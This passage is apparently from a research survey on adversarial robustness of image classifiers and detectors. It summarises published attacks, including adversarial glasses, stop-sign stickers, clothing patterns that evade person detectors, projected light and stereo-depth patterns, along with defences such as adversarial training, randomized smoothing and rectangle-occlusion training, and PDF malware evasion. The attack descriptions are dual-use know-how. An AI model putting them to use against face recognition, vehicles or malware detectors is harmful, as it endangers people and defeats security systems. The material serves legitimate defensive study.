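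Later results don't settle whether the ceiling is real. RobustBench had no model newer than 2024 when Bunzel surveyed it. Zimmerli and colleagues studied scaling in 2025, but they used visible changes such as geometric masks, altered textures and artistic styles. Across 36 models, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-point drop in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a 3.2-point drop. Larger models tended to have more training data, so the separate effects are uncertain. Six people classified over 93% of the masked pictures correctly even under the heaviest masks, so the objects were still recognisable. The attacks didn't search for the worst change to each pixel, so the results provide little evidence about a ceiling under AutoAttack.

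### Why robustness in one norm may not carry over

The cat-and-dog classifiers from earlier show that resisting one kind of change can make a model more vulnerable to another. The first scored the cat at 0.8 using 3,072 inputs with weights of 0.01, and the second scored it at 0.6 using 100 inputs with weights of 0.1. Only the second withstood ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

The attacker now has an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, or 7.84, which limits the sum of all the changes. The best strategy is to change the inputs with the largest weights. This lowers the first classifier's score by 7.84 × 0.01, or about 0.08, to 0.72. It lowers the second classifier's score by 0.78, to −0.18. The second classifier resists many small changes because it relies on fewer inputs, but that makes a few large changes more damaging.

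In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that no classifier for Tsipras and colleagues' task can have an average accuracy above 50% across ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, which is no better than guessing. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can turn the strong clue from +1 to −1 but hardly affects the average of the faint clues. An ℓ∞ attack can reverse that average but hardly affects the strong clue.

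Tramèr and Boneh found nearly the same conflict between ℓ∞ changes and rotations or shifts. If the inputs form a grid, moving the picture can hide the strong clue among the faint ones. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the strong clue could be in any of 49 positions. A classifier that ignores those positions resists shifts, but it then depends on the faint clues, which an ℓ∞ attack can reverse. They caution that real data are much more complicated than this task, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is inevitable for photographs.

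Rotations and shifts also far exceed the usual budget of eight steps per pixel value. Moving a photograph by one pixel can change a value on a sharp edge by up to 255 steps, though few people would notice the move. Training within the budget gives no direct protection against rotations, shifts, stickers or printed glasses.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested how robustness to one type of attack carries over to others, using 100 classes of ImageNet. They trained networks against five types of attack at several strengths, then tested each network against 32 attacks. Three of the five types limited the size of the perturbation, measured by the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm. A fourth altered the image's JPEG-compressed representation. The fifth, an elastic attack, warped the image by moving pixels smoothly to nearby positions.

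Training against strong elastic attacks improved resistance to them but reduced accuracy under every other type of attack. Compared with ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training was slightly worse against ℓ∞ attacks but better against all the others. The usual choice of ℓ∞ may therefore be a poor one for a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect.

Kang and colleagues also showed that such comparisons can easily mislead. For example, if the elastic attacks tested are stronger than the ℓ∞ attacks, a model may seem especially vulnerable to elastic changes only because the test was harder. They therefore drew only conclusions that held across a wide range of attack strengths.

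### Training against several kinds of change

Adversarial training can include more than one type of attack. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions. In the "max" version, the trainer attacks each image with every chosen type of attack and trains on the result with the highest loss. In the "avg" version, the trainer uses all the results. Both versions run a separate attack for each type, so computation grows in proportion to the number of types.

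On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under such attacks. When the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2000/255, accuracy fell to 16.4%. Training on both attacks raised this to 61.1% with the max version and 59.4% with the avg version. A single network that matched the best specialist against each attack might reach 66.2%. The max version fell about five points short of that, which is small compared with the nearly 45 points it gained.

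An attacker can also mix the two types. Tramèr and Boneh combined a reduced rotation or shift with a reduced ℓ∞ perturbation, for example using half of each budget. A network trained with the max version had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one type, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Handwritten digits were unexpectedly difficult. A network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks seemed robust to gradient-based attacks in all three norms, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Adversarial training itself had caused this gradient masking by teaching the network to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. The threshold blocks small ℓ∞ changes, because most of a digit image is black and the attacker can't raise a black pixel above it. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a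 few pixels far enough to cross the threshold, but gradient-based attacks don't find these changes because the gradient below the threshold is zero.

Later methods combine the attacks more closely. For instance, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced MSD, which compares the norms at each step of the attack instead of running separate attacks and comparing the results.

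*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) then tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against a much wider range of attacks: nine types, including colour changes and several kinds of distortion, at 20 strengths each. A model's score for each attack was its accuracy divided by that of a ResNet-18 trained specifically against that attack, multiplied by 100. A model with 30% accuracy would score 50 if the ResNet-18 had 60%.

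The highest average score was 67.76, but the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Every model therefore had at least one attack that reduced its accuracy to a few per cent at most, while guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Scoring a model on the worst of 180 attacks is a severe test, but an attacker needs only one that works.

Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The highest score against elastic attacks was only 38.48. The model with the highest average was trained on three norms and extra data, but a model trained only on ℓ2 attacks with synthetic images was close behind, averaging 65.44. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that ℓ2 training carries over fairly well.

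Larger models, more data and longer training helped less than they do against attacks bounded by a single norm. In separate experiments, Dai and colleagues found that ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Adding a million synthetic images improved the average score but not the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because the models became less robust to elastic attacks.

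Some kinds of robustness combine without conflict. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang trained a network on ImageNet photographs, and in each training step they applied to each image one of 24 transformations, including rotation, blur, brightness, snow and fog. They chose the transformation at random, without searching for the worst one. The network's average accuracy across the 24 attacks rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The original network had trained without data augmentation, which made it easier to improve on. The 50.0% is also an average over separate attacks, and an attacker free to choose among all 24 would lower accuracy further.

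### When adversarial training raises robust error

Adversarial training can even make a model less robust to the attack it trains on. Clarysse and colleagues showed that this can happen when training images are scarce and the attack visibly removes information about the object, for example by covering part of a bird with a black square.

A linear example shows why. Suppose one input is the signal, +6 for one class and −6 for the other, and 999 other inputs are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. With only 50 training examples, accidental patterns in the noise also separate the classes, by about 4.5 on each side. Ordinary training gives the signal more weight because it separates the classes better. If the attacker can change the signal by 4.5, adversarial training uses examples in which the signal is only ±1.5, so the classifier relies mainly on the accidental patterns, which are useless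 on new examples. By Clarysse and colleagues' formula, the error under attack is about 2% after ordinary training and 31% after adversarial training.

They found the same effect in neural networks. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, training against black squares of 2 by 2 pixels gave a higher error under that attack than ordinary training. On pictures of birds, training against changes in lighting did harm when there were fewer than 200 images. Both kinds of training helped once there were enough images. Searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training made the small-sample result worse, although stronger training attacks usually help against faint perturbations. Stopping training early did not remove the problem.

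This is a warning for anyone who wants to defend a specialised system by training it on a few dozen partly covered photographs. It doesn't cast doubt on the results for faint perturbations, where adversarial training uses tens of thousands of images or more and need not destroy the main clues in them.

### Adapting to new attacks

A defender could also update the model whenever a new type of attack appears. But simply retraining it on the new attack may weaken its resistance to older ones, as Kang and colleagues' elastic training did. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes continual robust training, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce this loss of resistance. The method adds a penalty based on the model's class scores during training, and they tested it on more than 100 combinations of attacks.

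Talluri notes that the method retains more resistance to earlier attacks but gives no guarantee against attack types missing from its training. The defender also has to discover a new attack and learn to generate examples of it before the update can begin, and the attacker can keep using that attack until then.

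## How attacks through physical objects differ

Most of the attacks described so far edit the numbers a model receives. An attacker who wears patterned glasses or puts a sticker on a sign can't do that, so the pattern must still work after a camera records it.

### What printing and photographing remove

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) began by attacking face-recognition networks digitally, allowing themselves to alter any pixel of the face. The attack always succeeded, changing pixel values by an average of only 1.7 steps out of 255. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 steps. An error about 13 times the size of the perturbation would almost certainly ruin it.

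Printing and photographing adversarial images weakens the most finely tuned perturbations most. Kurakin and colleagues tested attacks before and after this process, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their single-step attack left the classifier with 36.3% accuracy on the image files and 36.4% on photographs of the printouts. An iterative attack that pushed each image towards its least likely class left only 1.0% accuracy on the files, but 60.0% on the photographs. Each test used about 100 images, so small differences mean little, but the gap for the iterative attack is far too large to be chance. In separate tests, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the perturbations, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks.

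Distance has an effect similar to blur. Suppose a pattern is 200 pixels wide in a close photograph and 20 pixels wide in a distant one. Each pixel of the pattern in the distant photograph then averages about 100 pixels from the close one, so fine light and dark details cancel out. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) address this in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* by building patterns from larger blocks of uniform colour.

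An attacker who alters a road sign also cannot control the background, which changes as the car moves. Digital attacks often alter the background as well as the object.

### Averaging over many views

The usual solution is expectation over transformation, the averaging technique that also broke defences based on random resizing. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for attackers who want a particular wrong label. If any wrong label will do, the digital and physical problems look like this:

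Digital: maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Physical: maximise E [ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] over δ, subject to E [ d(t(x + δ), t(x)) ] ≤ ε

In the physical version, x is the object's original surface pattern and t is one way of viewing it, such as from the left in dim light. E is the average over a chosen range of views, T. The distance d compares the altered and original objects as they appear in the image, so the limit applies to what the camera records rather than to the ink on the surface. The attacker estimates both averages from a few simulated views at each step.

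Suppose an attacker can put one of two patterns on an object that a camera may see from ten views. The first pattern produces a loss of 10 from straight ahead but only 0.1 from each of the other nine views, where the model still assigns the true class a probability of 90%. The second produces a loss of 2 from every view, which corresponds to a probability of 14%. A digital attacker who has only the straight-ahead picture prefers the first pattern. A physical attacker prefers the second because its average loss across the ten views is 2, compared with 1.09 for the first.

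Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times and a turtle twice. They also made a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso, and the classifier labelled it that way in 59 of 100 photographs. It labelled unaltered copies of both objects correctly every time.

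A wider range of views generally requires a larger change. In simulation, patterns for objects that could turn in any direction needed roughly 100 times as much colour change per pixel as patterns for flat pictures that turned by at most 22.5 degrees. The method also doesn't guarantee success for views outside T, or even for every view inside it, because the average can be high even when some views fail.

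The result therefore depends on how well T matches reality. Athalye and colleagues used only simulated views. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, added real photographs of road signs, because a simulation may miss subtle physical effects. Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, trained a network to imitate how the physical world changes an image. They tested their attack on more than 3,000 photographs and report that it beat earlier methods by a large margin.

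### Large local changes and faint widespread ones

Sharif and colleagues' printed eyeglass frames cover about 6.5% of a 224-by-224-pixel face image, so the attacker can alter about 9,780 of its 150,528 colour values. The table compares such glasses with the largest change allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Colour values range from 0 to 1, and the glasses are assumed to typically change a value by 0.5.

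| | Faint change to the whole image | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values changed | 150,528 | about 9,780 |
| Change to each value | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | about 4,720 | about 4,890 |
| ℓ2 length | about 12 | about 49 |

The glasses exceed the ℓ∞ limit about sixteenfold and have about four times the ℓ2 length, but the sums of the changes are almost equal. For the simple linear classifier from the first section, with weights of equal size, the sum determines how far an attacker can move the score. The two attackers could move it about equally far, one with many tiny changes and the other with fewer large ones. Deep networks are not linear, but the example suggests how an attacker can make up for having so little area.

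Certified radii are much smaller than either change. The randomized-smoothing example had a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.64. The faint change is about 19 times that length, and the glasses are about 77 times. Even changing the red, green and blue values of a single pixel by 0.5 gives a length of 0.87, which is outside the certified radius. Certifying a radius of 49, enough to cover the glasses, from 100,000 noisy copies would require noise with a standard deviation of about 13, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no classifier could recognise a face through that much noise.

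A certificate of 0.64 provides no information about changes as large as those the glasses make. These figures don't show that the glasses will fool a model, though, because ordinary patterned frames can change just as many pixels by the same amount, and most face-recognition systems have to cope with them.

A physical attacker also has no fixed ε limit and usually only has to avoid suspicion. Sharif and colleagues want attacks that neither a bystander nor someone watching the camera feed would notice. *Invisible Mask* (2018) argues that the glasses Sharif's team used are conspicuous enough to arouse suspicion, and uses infrared light instead. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes later attacks that put the pattern on face masks or medical bandages. What looks suspicious depends on the place and the people there, so a defender can't easily express this limit as a perturbation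 set.

### The main kinds of physical attack

The adversarial glasses cost about 22 US cents to print. Three of the researchers wore them in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. Each avoided recognition in at least 80% of the photographs, although one needed larger frames against one of the networks. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and the target.

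Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign, hoping people would take them for graffiti or street art. A classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed-limit sign in all stationary tests and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car moving at up to 20 mph. The team had built this classifier for 17 kinds of sign and cropped each image by hand. With rougher cropping, the average success rate was 70%. These results do not establish how well such attacks would work against complete driving systems.

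Both attacks alter a particular person or object, while a universal patch works on many. Brown and colleagues made the best-known one in 2017. *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) describes it as a small piece of printed paper that makes a classifier output "toaster" when placed next to another object. Brown and colleagues also used expectation over transformation, but averaged over different scenes as well as different views.

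Patterns printed on clothing can also disrupt surveillance systems. Some make a detector miss the wearer. Others, according to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), interfere with systems that match pictures of the same person from different cameras. Fabric folds and moves in ways a flat sticker doesn't, and the designer has to allow for this.

Attackers can also project light instead of using a printed object. In one experiment that the same survey covers, researchers projected patterns onto the faces of 50 people and fooled two open-source face-recognition systems and a commercial one. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can adjust a projection much more easily than a print.

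### Attacks on depth estimation

Physical patterns can also make a vehicle or robot misjudge distance. Many of these machines use two cameras side by side. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images. Software finds matching points in the images, measures the shift between them, and calculates a distance that is inversely proportional to the shift.

Regular stripes make the matching ambiguous because one stripe looks much like the next. Suppose an object 10 metres away has a true shift of 20 pixels and stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. If the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, it measures a shift of 25 or 15 pixels and puts the object at 8 or 13.3 metres.

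A University of Florida team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it really was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can be enough. In September 2026 the university announced, in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, that the team had found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how often the attack works.

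Its claim that the vulnerability was previously overlooked is too strong. *DepthVanish* (2025) had already reported that repeated textures designed to mislead two-camera systems worked poorly once printed, and that separating them with regular gaps to form stripes made them much more effective. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested another patch on a vehicle with industrial-grade cameras. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) went further and designed patterns that make an object blend into the background in the depth estimate.

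The Florida result is more notable for the simplicity of the pattern and the range of systems it affects. Rampazzi also warns that a striped fence can cause the same error by accident. Nobody designed the fence to mislead a model, so it isn't an adversarial example, but it could make a car brake just as hard. The failure comes from how the software matches the two images, and the team's defences change that step instead of adding more training examples.

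Software that estimates depth from one camera infers distance from learned cues, such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground, rather than by matching. This approach has its own weaknesses. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack in which printed patches on a vehicle caused average errors of more than 6 metres.

### Cases near the boundary

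An attack that uses a photograph of a printed image is digital if the attacker can change the data after the last sensor has recorded them, and physical otherwise. The attack in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment is physical because the defender's camera photographs the printout. If the attacker instead takes the photograph and uploads the file, the attack is digital, and the attacker did not need to print the image.

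An adversarial image is a physical attack when a camera films it on a screen, and a digital one when the model receives the file directly. Bagley and colleagues displayed patches on screens beside life-sized cardboard figures so that they could repeat each test with the same size, position and angle, which makes comparisons between patches fairer. But a flat, glowing screen avoids the printer's colour errors and the folds of a T-shirt, so a patch that works on a screen may do worse on clothing.

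Tape over a sensor counts as a physical attack because it acts before the image forms, even though it changes neither the object nor the scene. Opaque tape is closer to ordinary sabotage than to an adversarial example, because a person looking at the black picture couldn't name the object either.

An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the object. Li and colleagues covered a camera lens with a translucent sticker, a clear sheet with small, carefully placed dots. The dots appeared only as faint blurs, and people could still recognise a keyboard that the classifier labelled a computer mouse. In tests with real video, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen wrong label about half the time. The sticker adds the same blurs to every picture, so a single pattern has to work for all views of the object.

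He and colleagues studied scratches on a camera's lens or its cover, which have little effect until a bright light, such as a headlight, hits them and creates a streak in the image. On a standard set of driving images, simulated streaks made vehicles seem up to 32% closer or 36% farther away, and tests with real scratched covers also produced substantial errors. The attacker needs access to the camera and affects only that vehicle, whereas a sticker on a road sign could affect many of the cars that pass it.

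## Digital defences tested against physically realizable attacks

Wu and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether defences against small perturbations also protect image classifiers from glasses and stickers designed to fool them. They chose adversarial training and randomized smoothing because nobody had broken either one. They attacked the defended models with simulated versions of Sharif and colleagues' glasses and Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers.

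### Glasses and stop-sign stickers

The face-recognition model identified ten people whose pictures came from VGGFace, a large collection of face photographs, and labelled 98.9% of 470 test pictures correctly. The simulated glasses covered 6.5% of each picture. The attacker knew everything about the model, chose the colours of the frames, and succeeded if the model misidentified the person.

The team trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 4/255 and 8/255. Training with 16/255 made no progress, so they also tried a curriculum that started at 4/255 and doubled ε in stages up to 32/255. For smoothing, they used noise levels of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with 1,000 noisy copies of each image.

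Neither defence worked well against the glasses. The best network, adversarially trained with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and no curriculum, had less than 40% accuracy under strong attacks, and its clean accuracy was below 70%. Curriculum training preserved more clean accuracy but gave much less robustness. With smoothing, accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks, and often to almost zero.

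To test the sticker attack, the team used a classifier for 16 kinds of road sign and 40 pictures of stop signs. 1,000 attack steps reduced the undefended model's accuracy from 100% to 25%. The best adversarially trained network, from the curriculum that stopped at 16/255, was 42.5% accurate, and most of the other such networks did little better than the undefended model. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 gave an average accuracy of 62.5% over repeated runs.

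Smoothing's 20-point lead over adversarial training on signs amounts to eight of the 40 pictures, and adversarial training did better on faces. The study is good evidence that both defences are inadequate against these attacks, but it doesn't establish which is better.

### Failed training or the wrong threat model

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. The training might have failed because ℓp perturbations are so difficult to resist, or it might have succeeded but prepared the models for the wrong changes. To find out, they attacked the models with the kinds of perturbation they were trained to resist.

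The defences did much better against digital attacks. On faces, a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero, while the 16/255 curriculum network kept 73.6%. On road signs, the same attack left the undefended model with 24.7% accuracy and the curriculum network, which had 42.5% against stickers, with 86.8%. Smoothing with σ = 1 kept 83.0% accuracy on faces under ℓ2 changes of length 3, compared with 3.2% for the undefended model.

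These results support the second explanation, that the threat model was wrong. The evidence has one gap, because the face results cover networks trained with a curriculum, but the network that did best against the glasses was trained without one.

Difficulty still matters, because it prevents the defender from raising ε until the budget covers a sticker. On road signs, the 32/255 curriculum network misclassified more than 90% of unaltered stop signs. A sticker can change a colour value by 128 steps or more, and an attacker who could do that across the whole image could turn any picture a uniform grey, which no classifier could resist. A useful threat model therefore has to allow large changes but limit their area.

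The linear cat-and-dog classifiers show why training on faint perturbations might help against a sticker in one case and hurt in another. Suppose a sticker covers 5% of the picture and shifts each covered input by 0.5 in the attacker's favour. The ordinary classifier uses all 3,072 inputs with weights of 0.01, so the sticker lowers its score by about 0.77, from 0.8 to 0.03.

The classifier that adversarial training favours has a score of 0.6 and uses only 100 inputs, with weights of 0.1. If those inputs are spread evenly, the sticker covers five of them and the score falls to 0.35, so this classifier is safer than the ordinary one. But if they are close together and the sticker covers 13, the score falls to −0.05 and the classifier labels the cat a dog. The ℓ∞ budget used in training does not affect where the inputs are.

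### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues then kept the min-max method of adversarial training but changed the set of allowed perturbations. In their rectangular occlusion attack, the attacker places a rectangle of fixed size on the image and chooses its position and contents. The rectangle covered about 10% of a face image or 5% of a road-sign image.

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the picture, a few pixels at a time, and compute the loss at each position. Keep the position with the highest loss.
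2. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle only, with a budget of 127.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.
3. Train the model on the resulting picture with its original label.

Running PGD at every position would take too long. Searching with a grey rectangle avoids this, but the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst for a patterned one. A faster version of the first step uses the gradient to pick the most sensitive positions, 30 on faces and 10 on signs, and computes the loss only for those.

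The network trained this way kept 90.5% accuracy against the stop-sign stickers after 1,000 attack steps. Its clean accuracy across all 16 kinds of sign was 92.5%, down from 98.7%. The faster version had 84% accuracy against stickers and 95.8% clean accuracy.

The 90.5% came from the best of 16 variants, which differed in the rectangle's shape, the search method and the number of PGD steps. The team compared them on the same 40 signs, so the best figure is probably slightly too high. But even the worst variant scored 71%, more than smoothing, so the improvement is convincing.

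The rectangles also helped against a square patch placed at random and designed to produce a particular wrong label. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for patches covering different shares of the image. The curriculum networks were trained on perturbations of up to 16/255.

| Defence | Faces, 5% | Faces, 20% | Faces, 25% | Signs, 5% | Signs, 20% | Signs, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
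| Curriculum adversarial training | 48.3 | 23.5 | 19.0 | 86.9 | 51.1 | 40.8 |
| Randomized smoothing | 62.0 | 24.7 | 16.0 | 83.3 | 48.8 | 33.1 |
| Training on rectangles | 98.7 | 81.2 | 24.2 | 90.7 | 72.3 | 58.7 |

On faces, training on rectangles protected well against patches twice the size used in training, but the protection collapsed when the patch covered a quarter of the picture. Both digital defences did worse than no defence against the smallest patch on faces, though they helped against patches of every size on signs.

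All these attacks were simulated, so printing did not degrade them. But the simulations also left out distance, blur and glare, which can make even an unaltered sign harder to recognise, so accuracy on real signs could still be lower. The data sets were small, and training used only rectangles.

### Later tests on other models

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), who included two of the original researchers, retrained five face-recognition networks on rectangles. They attacked the retrained networks with glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and face masks. The masks carried a coarse grid of 16 by 8 colours because cloth can't reproduce fine detail.

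After training with rectangles, the mask attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. The network from the original study kept over 70% accuracy against glasses and stickers but was very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, which has a different design, training cut the mask attack's success rate from 100% to 24% but helped much less against glasses and stickers. Masks cover more of the face than the training rectangles, which may explain why the original network was vulnerable to them, but not why training helped FaceNet most against masks. The benefit of training on one shape evidently depends on the network as well.

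In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) used three older networks to prepare ten patches, then tested them on 127 classifiers with 1,000 classes. Each patch covered about 5% of the picture. Three adversarially trained networks examined in detail lost 13 to 16 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 20 to 28 for three ordinary ones. The patches produced the attacker's chosen label on at most 0.5% of pictures with the adversarially trained networks, and on 1.7% to 10.6% with the ordinary ones.

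Adversarial training therefore seems to help somewhat, especially against an attacker who wants a particular label. But the patches weren't designed for the models tested, and Pintor and colleagues call the results approximate. One network lost only 6 points without adversarial training, though it was trained on far more data.

Object detectors are a more demanding test. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked three detectors with patterns designed to hide a person from the specific model being attacked. They used a patch and two clothing textures, one a repeating pattern and the other a camouflage design. The table shows average precision (%) for detecting people with ordinary training and with ℓ∞ adversarial training.

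| Detector | Training | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ℓ∞ | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | ℓ∞ | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | ℓ∞ | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Training on faint perturbations gave Faster R-CNN substantial protection against all three attacks, although it was not designed to stop them. The same training made FCOS more vulnerable to the patch and gave DN-DETR no protection against the textures. The training method also matters, since Faster R-CNN scored only 1.4% against the repeating texture when trained with another ℓ∞ method.

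Training on faint perturbations as well as patches can also make a detector more robust. When Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on square patches alone, it scored 1.6% against the repeating texture. Adding faint perturbations across the whole image raised the score to 24.9%. The texture covers most of a person's clothing, so training only on small patches prepares a detector poorly for it.

### Projected light

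In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) reported a more encouraging result for digital defences. They pointed a projector at a real stop sign and filmed it from different distances and angles. They then ran the video through two road-sign classifiers, before and after adversarially training them with the single-step fast gradient sign method.

Before adversarial training, the projections in dim light stopped one classifier from recognising the sign in 100% of frames and the other in 99.96%. After training, these rates fell to 0.06% and 20.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a percentage point. In somewhat brighter light, the attack's success rate against the second classifier fell only from 56.5% to 48.2%.

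This defence may work better against projected light than against stickers. Projected light can cover the whole sign, and it produces a narrower range of colours than ink because the sign's own red shows through. The change is therefore more like a whole-image perturbation, although it is clearly visible.

However, Lovisotto and colleagues didn't adapt their attack to the defences. They designed the projections for the undefended networks and replayed the same videos to the defended ones. Even without a defence, a projection can fail on a network it wasn't designed for. In their dim-light tests, a projection designed for the first classifier fooled the second, also undefended, in only 6.8% of frames. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from changing the network's weights, which any retraining would do. An attacker who designed new projections for the defended networks might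 do much better.

### Malicious PDF files

The question also arises in malware detection. A detector typically converts a file into a list of features, and a defender can train it against small changes to that list. But a real attacker has to change the file itself and keep the malicious code working.

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) compared feature-based training with training against a realizable attack, using detectors of malicious PDFs. In feature-based training, they penalised the simulated attacker according to the size of its changes to the features, measured by ℓ2 distance. For the realizable attack, they used EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF, then runs each new version in an isolated environment to check that it is still malicious. The table gives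 the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

| Detector | Features | No added defence | Trained on feature changes | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | File structure | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | File structure | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate | Content and metadata | 2% | 100% | 96% |

Norm-based training worked perfectly for PDFRate but was much less effective for the two detectors that examine how a file's parts are connected. At settings meant to produce very few false alarms, it also made the detectors raise more of them or miss more ordinary malware.

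The team narrowed the gap by identifying conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the malicious code. One example is the part of a PDF that runs a script when someone opens the file. Keeping these features fixed in the simulated attack made feature-based training effective for the structural detectors too. As with the rectangles, making the simulated attack more like the real one improved the defence.

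Training on a realizable attack sometimes produced the weaker defence. Detectors trained on EvadeML were fragile against other realizable attacks, while those trained on feature changes that left conserved features intact resisted all of them well. A simplified threat model can therefore have an advantage if it includes the constraints that matter, because it doesn't tie the defence to one attacker's method.

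### When digital robustness carries over

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) looked for a general rule by training models in three fields on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute to generate, and testing them on realistic ones.

For detecting traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), PGD training raised accuracy under a realistic attack from 0% to 100% on one data set. Against an attack that substitutes synonyms in film reviews, training on misspelled words raised accuracy from 5.5% to 9.3%, while training on the synonym attack itself raised it to 17.7%. For Windows malware, accuracy under a realistic attack was 76.8% with PGD training and 76.3% without it, but training on the realistic attack raised it to 95.2%. Training on four times as many unrealistic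 examples didn't help with text or malware.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the attacks change an example. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets but 0.39 for malware, where the realistic attack also made far larger changes. Both botnet attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port.

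This account fits the botnet and malware results but is incomplete. For text, the similarity was about 0.9 and the changes were of similar size, yet the protection was only partial. The synonym attack produced a wider variety of examples than the misspellings covered. In the malware test, the PGD examples may also have been less useful because they came from a neural network, while the detector was a random forest.

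The image results broadly follow the same pattern. Training on faint perturbations is most likely to help when the physical attack exploits the same weaknesses as those perturbations, which widespread textures and projected light sometimes seem to do. It is least reliable when the attacker makes large changes to a small area that the model depends on. But Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR had opposite results under identical types of attack, so nobody can predict the benefit from the attack alone. Measuring the overlap in weaknesses in advance requires examples of the realistic attack, and a defender who has those can test the model on them directly.

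## Defences designed for patches and printed textures

A sticker or printed shirt changes only part of the image, and its pattern often differs measurably from its surroundings. Some defences use these properties to find the pattern or weaken its effect, and others train the model to cope with it. These defences stop many patches designed for an undefended model. Physical attacks remain unresolved because the defences do much worse against large patterns designed with knowledge of the defence, and because certificates cover only patches of limited size.

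Most of the evidence concerns person detectors. The attacker wants the detector to miss someone, and the defence works if the detector still finds that person.

### How the defences work

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) sort the defences into four families: masking suspicious regions, filtering unusual internal features, adversarial training, and adding a protective frame.

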